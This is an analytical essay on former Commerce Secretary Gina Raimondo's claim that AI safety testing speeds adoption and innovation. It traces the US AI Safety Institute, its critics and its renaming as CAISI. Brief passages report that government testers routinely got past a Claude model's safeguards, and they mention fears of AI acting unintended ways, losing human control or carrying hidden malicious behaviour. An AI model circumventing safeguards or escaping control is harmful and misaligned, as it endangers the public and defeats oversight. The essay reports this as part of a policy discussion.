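# Gina Raimondo's position that AI safety and innovation go together

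## Raimondo's argument that safety testing leads to innovation

Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist and governor of Rhode Island, was US Secretary of Commerce from March 2021 to January 2025. In her last two years in office, she came to argue that testing AI systems for safety helps the AI industry because safety creates trust, trust speeds adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation. Her department used this argument to answer people who feared that safety work would slow AI down.

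The department did its AI work through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency, which is not a regulator. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust. They agreed to security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and faced no legal penalty for breaking these commitments. Raimondo helped secure them, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. President Trump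 revoked it in January 2025.

On 1 November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST. Its staff would test frontier models (the most capable at the time), write guidance for developers and do research. Pre-deployment testing matters most for the trust argument. It means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it. Companies took part by agreement because the institute had no legal power over them. The Trump administration later renamed it. Britain launched its own institute at the same summit, and other countries followed. TIME reported that by November 2024 an international network linked the European Commission with the institutes of the US, the UK, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

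### How the wording developed

Raimondo's early statements do not argue that safety leads to innovation. In July 2023, she and Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, published *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* in the *Financial Times*. They described the company commitments as a start on limiting near-term risks "while fostering innovation", treating safety and innovation as two separate aims.

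At Bletchley Park a little over three months later, she tied safety and innovation together somewhat more closely. According to her prepared text (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit*), the administration's approach was to "manage AI's risks so that we can maximize its potential". This made managing risk a means to AI's benefits in general, rather than to innovation specifically, and she didn't explain how one would lead to the other. (Her prepared texts are not transcripts. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* quoted her at Bletchley as adding that "the private sector must step up", a line missing from the published text.) In February 2024 her department still presented safety and innovation side by side. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's AI Roundtable* paraphrased her as expressing a "simultaneous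 commitment to AI safety and AI innovation".

Raimondo made the causal claim on 21 May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul. "Safety fosters innovation," she said in a written statement in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The document she was releasing, the US AISI's Strategic Vision, gave the steps in between: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* quoted that sentence. Three weeks later, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, put it on a slide headed "Our belief" in a deck that NIST issued together with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024).

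Raimondo kept using the older formula for a while. In a radio interview during the week of the Seoul summit, NPR's *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act" on AI* (2024), she spoke of putting "a lid on the risk" so that the opportunities could develop. She used nearly the same image that September in the Associated Press' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*.

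Kelly attributed the view behind the argument to Raimondo, her boss, in an interview on 31 July 2024 with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen asked what she would say to people who think that being safe means slowing down AI research or adoption. In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly replied that Raimondo had "said many times" that safe innovation was the Commerce Department's goal, and that "we don't see these two things at odds". She then gave the sequence as the institute's own. The institute published the sentence that made the view famous, but it is unclear who drafted it.

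Raimondo herself gave the full sequence from safety to innovation in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, at the first meeting of the international network. Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, puts it in one sentence: "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation." According to TIME, when she spoke she began with "Safety is good for innovation", went through the links one by one, and ended with "We need that virtuous cycle." Neither the opening nor the virtuous cycle is in the prepared text. For the sequence to be a cycle, more innovation would also have to lead back to more safety, or at least to more trust, and she did not say how it would.

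Raimondo made this argument in response to worries about slowing innovation, right after assuring the audience that the institute was not a regulator, according to *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024). The reasons she gave for wanting tests were the risks of AI, including bioterrorism.

Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, also made this link at the same meeting. She described safety as a tool for building confidence so that people can adopt AI, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*.

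### What each step assumes

Raimondo's argument begins with safety, but the US AISI produced tests. Her argument therefore depends on tests finding the dangers that matter and on someone acting on the results. She told NPR that the government would test all of the most sophisticated models before release "so that we can be sure" they would do what their makers intended. Her prepared speech in November was more cautious. She conceded that the science was not yet where it needed to be, and she named two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as partners in voluntary testing. The Strategic Vision listed underdeveloped testing methods and a lack of standard metrics among the problems the institute existed to solve. Kelly told CSIS that even developers could not always explain their models' outputs and kept being surprised by new capabilities.

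In their first joint test, the institute and its British counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological and cyber capabilities, performance on software tasks, and how well its safeguards held up against harmful requests. Both found that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards, TIME reported, which matched earlier research on other companies' systems. The result supports the case for testing, but finding a weakness makes the model safer only if the developer then repairs the safeguards or holds the model back, and that decision remained the developer's.

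**From safety to trust.** This step assumes that people hear about the tests, believe the testers, and have worries that the tests address. The last assumption looks the weakest, on Raimondo's own evidence. Early in the San Francisco speech, she said that workers were worried about their jobs, parents about explicit deepfakes of their children, and national security experts about bioterrorism. She went on to say that the US AISI concentrated on national security and public safety. A clean biosecurity test does not reassure a worker who fears unemployment. If anything, it gives the worker more reason to worry, because an employer can deploy a model that is found to be safe. Raimondo addressed this worry under a separate principle, that AI should serve people, and offered retraining and choices about automation as the remedy. That remedy is not part of the sequence that leads from testing to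 innovation.

People would not necessarily hear about the tests either. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes how developers reported their own test results to Raimondo's department under the order, and Kelly told CSIS that the government kept those reports confidential. The institute's guidance encouraged companies to publish more of this information themselves. The slogan also leaves out that tests deserve trust only if they sometimes produce bad results, and that a bad result ought to lower trust in the model concerned. Testing can reliably make people's trust better placed, which may mean they trust a model more or less than before.

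The step from trust to adoption holds where distrust is what keeps people from using AI. Allen offered the most concrete version of this step in the CSIS interview. The institute had just issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and Allen suggested that a bank's chief technology officer might take it to Google or Microsoft and ask for proof that the company follows it before offering the product to customers. Kelly agreed. This is plausible because it requires only a few professional buyers to read the guidance and no change in public opinion. But the guidance fits a bank's concerns only loosely, because it dealt with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, while a bank is likely to worry first about whether the system gives its customers wrong answers.

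Other things also hold back adoption. In the same conversation, Allen described a first-rate programmer who had found AI systems of little use a year earlier and now worked with them all day. The systems had improved, and Allen did not mention trust. Raimondo has since pointed to another obstacle that safety testing would do little to address. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she said she expected AI's productivity gains to spread more slowly than Silicon Valley predicts, partly because companies need time to "rewire themselves".

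Raimondo gave little argument for the step from adoption to innovation, perhaps because it sounds obvious. Companies can use the revenue and feedback from customers to improve their products. After leaving office, she made a related point about competition with China, telling an interviewer in McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness* that "diffusion is the way to win in tech".

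"Innovation" can mean building better AI models or finding uses for the models people already have. Raimondo's main example in San Francisco was of the second kind: AI could make cancer drugs cheaper and faster to develop. According to her prepared text, 97 percent of cancer drug candidates never make it out of clinical trials. Wider adoption of AI plainly helps with this kind of innovation. But people who say that safety work slows innovation usually mean that it slows the pace at which laboratories build and release new models, and faster drug discovery doesn't directly answer that complaint.

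### Two claims that do not need the chain

Raimondo and Kelly each added a reason that would stand even if the public never heard of a single test.

Raimondo also said in the prepared speech that testing avoids the risk of "overly burdensome regulation" that could stifle the industry. She was assuming that the alternative to modest safety work is heavy-handed law, presumably after something has gone wrong, and that early testing makes such a law less likely. Industry behaviour fits this reasonably well. O'Brien and Ortutay reported that tech industry groups backed by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were mostly pleased with the department's voluntary approach and wanted Congress to make the institute permanent, as one would expect if the companies see voluntary testing as cheaper than regulation, whatever they think about trust.

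The claim is slightly at odds with what she had told the Associated Press two months earlier, that "we probably need to move beyond a voluntary system" and that Congress should act. The two positions are compatible if a legal duty to test counts as light regulation and something broader counts as burdensome, but she did not say which rules she would consider burdensome. She has continued to fear a backlash, and later told Masters of Scale that if AI's effects on society get bad enough "the government will shut down AI", this time because of mass unemployment.

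Kelly's claim was about accidents. If something goes wrong, she told CSIS, "that can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation", and Allen added that it would block adoption too. As with insurance, every model has to be tested, but the benefit comes only when a test stops a disaster that would otherwise have set the whole field back. This is probably the stronger of the two supporting claims because it doesn't depend on a theory of public opinion or of Congress. It does depend heavily on testing being able to establish whether a model is safe, since a test that misses a dangerous model provides no protection.

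### Allen's electric car

After Kelly recited the sequence, Allen backed it with a comparison that he called imperfect. He said that if an electric car had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames, far fewer people would buy it, and that more would if it were made safer. He thought the same was true of AI. He moved straight on to the executive order, so Kelly neither endorsed the comparison nor qualified it.

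Allen's example works well as far as it goes, because buyers know and care about the defect, and repairing it makes a better product. But it leaves out how long the repair takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the car would be on sale for ten years and the repair would take up the first. If the fires would frighten off half the buyers, the maker sells more by waiting, with nine years' worth of full sales instead of five. If they would frighten off only one buyer in twenty, the maker sells more by not waiting, with nine and a half years' worth instead of nine. The break-even point is one buyer in ten, the same as the share of the selling period that the repair takes up. This calculation ignores rivals who might take the market in the meantime, and it ignores harm to people in the cars. Safety work can therefore make up for the sales lost to delay, depending on how long it takes and how many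 buyers the danger would keep away.

A bigger difference is that a car fire harms the person who bought the car, while a criminal who uses an AI model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon mostly harms people who never bought the model. A bank or hospital that uses the same model for paperwork is no worse off than anyone else, so buyers have little reason to pay extra to prevent such attacks. The comparison therefore suits faults in the product itself, such as the hallucinations Raimondo mentioned to NPR, better than the national security risks her institute focused on.

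Allen had touched on this problem earlier in the CSIS interview, when he asked why the government should test at all if companies already want to sell safe products. Kelly answered that the stakes were very high and the technology was moving fast, that the government had expertise on cyber and biological threats that companies lacked, and that someone needed to set a common standard because laboratories and nonprofits were all issuing different ones. These are good reasons for public testing, but they are strongest for the risks that buyers would not pay to remove. They are therefore only partly reasons to expect customers to reward the US AISI's work.

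Kelly compared AI with aviation, where American safety rules have spread around the world. She suggested that the US led on aviation safety in order to fuel innovation. Aviation safety also protects the customers, who are on the plane. She acknowledged that aviation rules are requirements, while the institute could offer only guidance and best practices.

### A modest claim or a strong one

Raimondo could be read as saying that the benefits of some safety testing, in wider adoption and prevented disasters, outweigh the time it takes. That claim is a matter of degree, and evidence could support it for one kind of test but not another. She could also be read as making the stronger claim that safety never slows development, which a single counterexample would disprove.

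Parts of Raimondo's San Francisco speech are hard to reconcile with the strong claim, though some of her phrases sound like it. She wrote that the institute's work "will not stifle innovation – it's essential to it", and "Safety is good for innovation" has no qualification attached. But she also wrote, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released," and Government Technology quotes her saying nearly the same aloud. Holding back a model causes delay, at least for that model. In the prepared text she also warned against a single-minded focus on speed and called for developing AI "at a pace that allows us to adjust", a reference to jobs. She softened one of these passages when she spoke, though she was still telling a room full of AI developers that some things should wait. In the prepared text, pushing ahead as fast as possible without thought was neither "right or smart".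 In the version TIME quotes, advancing AI is "the right thing to do" and only the thoughtless rush is unwise.

The modest reading fits nearly everything Raimondo said, and it is the one worth testing against evidence. On that reading, her line in the speech that "this isn't about slowing innovation" means that slowing innovation is not the purpose, and that although individual releases may come later, the total over the years should still be larger. The modest reading also explains why she did not make safety conditional on the trust argument being right. Her first principle in San Francisco was that developers cannot release models that will endanger people, and she made no exception for releases that would help innovation.

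Her later remarks do not resolve the tension. In 2026 she told Masters of Scale that she did not know what "slowing down AI" even means, and asked how anyone would do it globally. In the same answer she said that the government needs to test models before companies release them. A company that had to hold back a finished model for a government test would probably consider that a slowdown, at least for the length of the test.

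## Raimondo's statements on catastrophic and national security risks

Raimondo wanted AI models tested for reasons that had little to do with innovation. In July 2023 she began warning that people could use AI to do serious harm, and that November she began warning that AI systems might do things nobody intended. By the end of her term she had also warned of mass unemployment and, citing other people, human extinction. She usually gave each danger a sentence or two and seldom explained how it would happen.

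### Misuse

In their July 2023 article, Blinken and Raimondo listed false information, bias, repressive uses of AI, and the risk of "proliferating the knowledge to make a bioweapon or conduct a cyber attack". This last concern assumes that lack of knowledge is now a major obstacle for would-be attackers. If getting materials or doing the laboratory work is harder, a model that can only explain things adds less danger.

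At Bletchley Park that November, Raimondo asked every country to help keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands". She used the same phrase in TIME's *Gina Raimondo* (2024), where she gave AI-enhanced cybercrime and bioterrorism as examples. In San Francisco she was more specific and spoke of "malicious non-state actors".

Raimondo thought the US and China could cooperate against terrorists because terrorists threaten every government. She told NPR in May 2024 that she could imagine the two countries reaching a common standard on AI applied to nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. She still held this view in July 2026, when she appeared on the One Decision podcast episode *US-China AI Race (ft Gina Raimondo), Kyiv Shakeup, Kash to Moscow*. She agreed when its host Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, compared the problem to nuclear disarmament talks. She said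 the Biden administration had started such work with China and that she thought the Trump administration was continuing it, though too slowly.

The shared interest is clearest for bioterrorism, since neither government gains if a terrorist group acquires a pathogen. It is less clear for nuclear weapons, because each military might see an advantage in using AI in its own forces. Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which arms control inspectors could count, because anyone can hide a copied model file.

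### Systems that do not act as intended

In her Bletchley speech, Raimondo warned of misuse and also of the danger that advanced systems "may not operate as we intend". She told NPR that without proper testing, the most sophisticated models "can do things that the developers didn't even think they were capable of", and mentioned hallucinations and other unpredicted behaviour.

A model may have an ability that its developer has not discovered, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. A separate problem is that it may behave in ways its developer tried to prevent, of which hallucination is a mild example. Testers look for hidden abilities by pushing a model as hard as they can on difficult tasks. Finding bad behaviour requires watching the model in many situations, and testers may never reproduce the one that matters. The US AISI started with hidden abilities. Kelly (2024), in *U.S.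 AI Safety Institute*, gave its "initial focus" as capabilities that could threaten national security.

### Extinction and the replacement of human work

Raimondo made her strongest statement about AI's dangers in San Francisco in November 2024. In her prepared text, she wrote that AI could "replace the human mind – and with that, all of us and our work". She then wrote that some experts "even worry it could go off the rails and lead to our ...", a fear she neither endorsed nor dismissed.

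She then asked why people would choose to let AI replace them, cause widespread unemployment and compromise global security. She did not mention extinction there, although she went on to warn against sleepwalking "into our own undoing". The speech shows that she thought the fear of extinction serious enough to raise with AI developers and officials, but not that she shared it.

She was right that some experts held this view. TIME's report on the meeting named Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on AI, among those who fear that humanity may be unable to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a panel at the same event that loss of control was a serious concern.

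### Testing across government and staying ahead of China

On the day of the San Francisco speech, the US AISI announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members came from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members would develop new tests, assess risks jointly and attack models to find weaknesses. They would cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The announcement did not list loss of control among these areas, but the list was open-ended.

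The TRAINS task force was needed because few people outside government can judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerously accurate. It continued after Raimondo left office. The Trump administration re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies.

Her other remedy was for the US to keep its lead, which she told TIME in September 2024 was the best way to protect national security. She also said that "the real solution" to abuses of AI was technology. To preserve the lead, her department restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. When Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just below the limits, she threatened to control any such redesign "the very next day", according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In December 2023 she said that the US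 was "a couple of years ahead" and would deny China America's best technology (Breaking Defense, 2023). By December 2024 her emphasis had changed, and she told Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that subsidies for American chipmaking mattered more.

A lead in AI is a good defence against a rival government with better AI, but a weaker one against terrorists, who would use the most capable model they could get, which might well be American. A lead can still give defenders time. If American developers reach a dangerous capability two years before anyone else, defenders have up to two years to repair software or stockpile vaccines, provided that nobody steals or misuses the American model in the meantime.

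Relying on a lead for safety also makes delay riskier, because every month a company spends on testing shortens the lead. Raimondo didn't say how much of the lead she would give up for better testing. A test that takes a few weeks seems acceptable with a two-year lead, but the choice would be harder with a smaller one.

### Customers' trust and other people's safety

These warnings fit the trust argument poorly because a bioweapon, unlike a fire in Allen's electric car, would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Customers could therefore have little incentive to demand safeguards against one.

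Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $50 million a year to society. If the company's customers would suffer 2 percent of the damage, the safeguard is worth only $1 million a year to them. A safeguard costing $10 million would then benefit society by more than it costs, but the customers would not recover its cost. Customers would probably pay even less than $1 million, because each gets the same protection whether or not they pay.

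Banks and hospitals buy AI and are also obvious targets for cyberattacks, but buying from a careful developer doesn't protect them if the attacker can use a careless developer's model. They need every developer with a capable model to be careful, and they can't bring that about through their own purchases.

Customers may still care about more than their own safety. A bank might drop a supplier whose model had helped terrorists, out of conscience or to protect its reputation. An attack could also bring a political backlash against the whole industry, which gives every AI company some reason to prevent attacks. But a careful company pays the full cost of precautions that also benefit its competitors. Raimondo described this problem in relation to jobs when she told Masters of Scale that no company gains from social unrest or a regulatory backlash, and that avoiding them is "often a collective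 action problem". The same reasoning applies to bioweapons, and it supports a rule for every company over reliance on customers' trust.

In her San Francisco speech, Raimondo compared AI with supply chains, which she said "unchecked market forces" had made brittle at the expense of American workers and national security. She had said much the same about semiconductors in CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024): "We just pursued profit over national security." She responded with billions of dollars in subsidies and legally binding export controls for chips. Her department's tests of AI models were voluntary, although she also wanted Congress to act.

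In the task force announcement, Raimondo called safe AI innovation "not just an economic priority" but a matter of public safety and national security. She seems to have recognized that the security case for testing doesn't depend on the trust argument, since a test that prevents a bioweapon attack is worth doing even if it wins no customers.

### Two statements on speed

In her prepared text for San Francisco, Raimondo said she did not mean to slow innovation, but she also called for a pace that lets workers adjust. She repeated the call at the end, asking developers to work "at a pace that works for all humanity". The two positions are hard to reconcile, because the request was necessary only if developers were moving too fast for people to adjust, and in that case she was asking them to slow down.

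The statements can be partly reconciled by separating the development of AI from its use to replace staff. Companies could then keep improving their models while employers introduced them gradually. This reading fits Raimondo's call for AI to supplement workers rather than replace them entirely, but it doesn't quite fit the text's reference to the pace of "developing AI" or its closing appeal to the people building the technology.

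Separating the two also creates a problem for the trust argument, which treats faster adoption as a benefit. Workers lose jobs to AI when employers adopt it, so if safety testing sped up adoption, as Raimondo hoped, people would have less time to adjust. Her remedy, retraining, can work only if it happens before the job losses.

### After leaving office

Since January 2025 Raimondo has talked mostly about jobs, a subject that is personal for her. CBS News reported that her father lost his job in 1983, when the watch company Bulova closed its Rhode Island factory and moved the work to China.

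Raimondo made her bluntest forecast in a McKinsey interview from the spring of 2025 or later (it is undated, but she comments on President Trump's triple-digit tariffs). She said that if AI advanced at the current rate without help for workers, "we will get 10 to 15 percent unemployment", along with political violence. She added that "no company will unilaterally slow down", so governments, trade associations and business leaders would have to step in. It is unclear whether she wanted them to slow AI down or only to organise help for workers.

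By June 2026 she was less certain about the forecast and had dismissed the idea of slowing down. She told Masters of Scale that nobody knows how AI will affect jobs and that "there's no crisis now". In 2024 she had asked developers to move at a pace that workers could adjust to, but now she was trying to help workers adjust faster. That month she and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that tests ways to retrain workers and move them into new jobs. It began with more than $500 million and partnerships with four states. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that its backers included Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Raimondo is thus no longer independent of the companies whose models her department used to test, which is relevant to her argument against slowing them down.

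Her explanation of public distrust has changed too. She told One Decision that China was far ahead of the US in using AI, largely because Americans fear for their jobs, and that the US could not lead until it had a credible plan for workers. This is similar to her argument about trust, but with job security in place of safety testing. A plan for workers would address the public fear she describes, but it would give companies no additional reason to prevent a bioweapon attack.

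Her support for regulation is limited. In April 2026 she said that the US should not follow Europe's lead because Europe "has no great AI companies", according to Axios' *Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run*. This is weak evidence against European rules, since Europe also differs from the US in its supply of investment and in many other ways, but it suggests she thinks some regulation hinders innovation. Three months later she told One Decision that "we need regulations ASAP" on safety, cybersecurity and bioterrorism. The two remarks are compatible if she wants strict rules for a few extreme dangers and light ones elsewhere.

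Raimondo still wants the government to test models before release, but she does not appear to have commented publicly on the renaming of the institute she founded. In November 2026 she told a Harvard audience that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would act on jobs before a massive crisis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). RAISE US avoids depending on federal action by working with governors and employers, but she told Masters of Scale that testing "needs to be done by the federal government".

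## The objection that safety policy slows AI down

While Raimondo was in office, the strongest opposition to her department's AI work came from Republican politicians and venture capitalists. They thought government safety policy would slow AI down, let the largest companies dominate the market, or both. Most attacked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which her department helped carry out, and did not mention her.

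### The case for leaving AI alone

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is one critic who did declare a belief in accelerationism. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He published this two weeks before Raimondo announced the US AISI, so he was not responding to her. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value. If that holds for AI, a delay that costs a developer $1 million costs everyone else about $49 million, and the developer has little reason to consider the larger loss.

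This is a serious argument, but it doesn't settle whether to test. In the electric car example, a repair that takes up a tenth of the selling period pays for itself if it wins back one buyer in ten. Multiplying the value of every sale by 50 doesn't change that break-even point, because the sales lost to delay and the sales won by safety both become more valuable. Andreessen also has to show that progress compounds, so that an early delay does more harm than a later one. He claims that it does, citing the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that technological advances feed on themselves. But this is a better argument against halting research than against testing a finished model, since a laboratory can work on its next model while testers examine the last one.

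Andreessen also complained about who gains from regulation. According to Fortune (2023), he compared supporters of AI rules to the Baptists who backed Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining the country, and to the bootleggers who backed it because they stood to get rich selling alcohol illegally. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that in July 2024 he said Biden's order would create "an OPEC of AI". That month, in *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups, which their firm invests in.

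In a letter to Raimondo dated 1 July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that the order would "preemptively chill AI innovation" and protect established companies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He pointed to its reporting requirements for developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. These requirements are far less restrictive than a cartel, which limits supply, so his charge depends mostly on a prediction about what would follow them. Much of the letter was about staffing, because Cruz suspected that AI companies and their allies were shaping policy from inside the government.

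He expanded on this theory at the end of the month, when the committee considered a bill to establish the US AISI in law. In remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that AI companies exaggerate dangers that are "all theoretical", place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, and said it would drive "real innovation across the Pacific to China". But he also said that Congress could guard against some AI risks now, and gave cybersecurity vulnerabilities as his first example. The US AISI planned to test for cyber risks too, so he and Raimondo disagreed less about the dangers than about who should deal with them.

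Donald Trump raised this objection in his 2024 campaign platform, which promised to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation". O'Brien and Ortutay noted after the election that he had not made clear which parts of the order he disliked.

The most complete version of this objection came from Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February 2025, at a successor to the Bletchley summit. He mentioned neither Raimondo nor her institute. He said that restricting AI "when it is just beginning to take off" would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space" and paralyse a promising technology, according to the text reproduced in World Commerce Review's *AI*. Under Europe's data protection law, he said, smaller firms must pay endless compliance costs, risk massive fines, or block European users. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit.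 He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

Vance's point about timing is probably the best part of the accelerationist case. Early in a technology's life, officials know least about which dangers are real and which companies will be good at making it, and a badly chosen rule can shape the market for years. Raimondo took the same uncertainty as a reason to learn about the models through modest testing, partly to avoid heavier rules later. Vance's argument is much weaker against that kind of testing than against detailed regulation, where it is strong.

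David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's AI czar, gave a more precise version of the incumbents argument in late 2026, when he called a plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for mandatory risk assessments and outside audits "regulatory capture". He said that such rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If an assessment cost $5 million, it would take 0.05 percent of a laboratory's $10 billion revenue but half of a startup's $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made a similar point about certification, for which the largest laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

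People who want regulation can share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought it was foolish of Trump to say that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, writes that Sacks's own alternative was product liability, under which companies would release what they liked and pay for the harm. That could work well for ordinary defects, but it works badly for the disasters Raimondo warned about. The small developers Sacks wants to protect could never pay for the damage from a $100 billion attack, and a company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

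### Not a regulator

Raimondo's main reply was that the US AISI, which could not forbid a release, was "not in the business of stifling innovation". The Senate bill would have kept its standards voluntary, and its Republican sponsors included Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. The committee approved it by voice vote, MeriTalk reported, after Cruz had called it a bill for a "radical AI Safety Institute".

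The fixed-cost argument is also a weak objection to what the institute did. The institute tested frontier models, which only a few wealthy companies could build. A startup that built a product on someone else's model had nothing to submit. VandeHei and Allen noted the usual reply to Sacks, that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them. That is a reason to test some small models, but a safety policy that wide would reach the companies Sacks is worried about.

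Industry support was broad. In October 2024, ITI, a technology trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group for AI policy, led more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to authorize the institute, including its pre-deployment testing (ITI and ARI, 2024). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association praised Raimondo for her "ambitious strategic vision". Jason Oxman, ITI's chief executive, came close to repeating the trust argument when he called the institute critical to "building trust in continued AI innovation and adoption" in ARI's *Leading tech advocacy and industry groups call on Congress*.

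Support from the largest companies is awkward evidence, though. It suggests they did not expect testing to slow them much, but a believer in regulatory capture would predict exactly the same signatures. The smaller signatories are more informative. They included Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which share AI models and research openly, and the startup investor SV Angel. If the institute had looked like a device for shutting out newcomers, these organisations would have had good reason to stay away. (Andreessen Horowitz did not sign.)

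Raimondo weakened her reply when she suggested moving beyond a voluntary system. A critic could therefore accept that the US AISI was harmless and still oppose it as the first step towards something harmful.

Others replied by comparing AI to other regulated industries. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden administration official, said that lanes, guardrails and road rules had produced cars that "could roll a lot faster", according to ABC News' *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations*. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) responded to Sacks by noting that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. These examples show that an industry can thrive under regulation, which few critics deny, but not how fast it would have grown under lighter rules.

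### From US AISI to CAISSI

The institute survived when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a month later its future looked doubtful. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, recounted reports by Axios and Bloomberg that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those on probation. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new. Kelly had already announced that she was leaving. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that closing the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

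Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security", and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name Raimondo or give an example of a standard that had limited anyone. The institute had issued only voluntary guidance, so it is unclear which limits he meant.

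In the same announcement, his department said that CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This was close to what the US AISI had been doing, but CAISI also had new tasks. It was to compare American and foreign systems and look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI from adversaries. It was also to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, whereas Raimondo had built an international network to agree on safety testing.

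Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw the institute's "core mission under a new name" and said the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". Carson is closer to the truth about the testing, but Carvao better describes the reasons officials gave for it. NIST also kept part of the trust argument when it later announced an initiative to ensure that the next generation of AI is "widely adopted with confidence".

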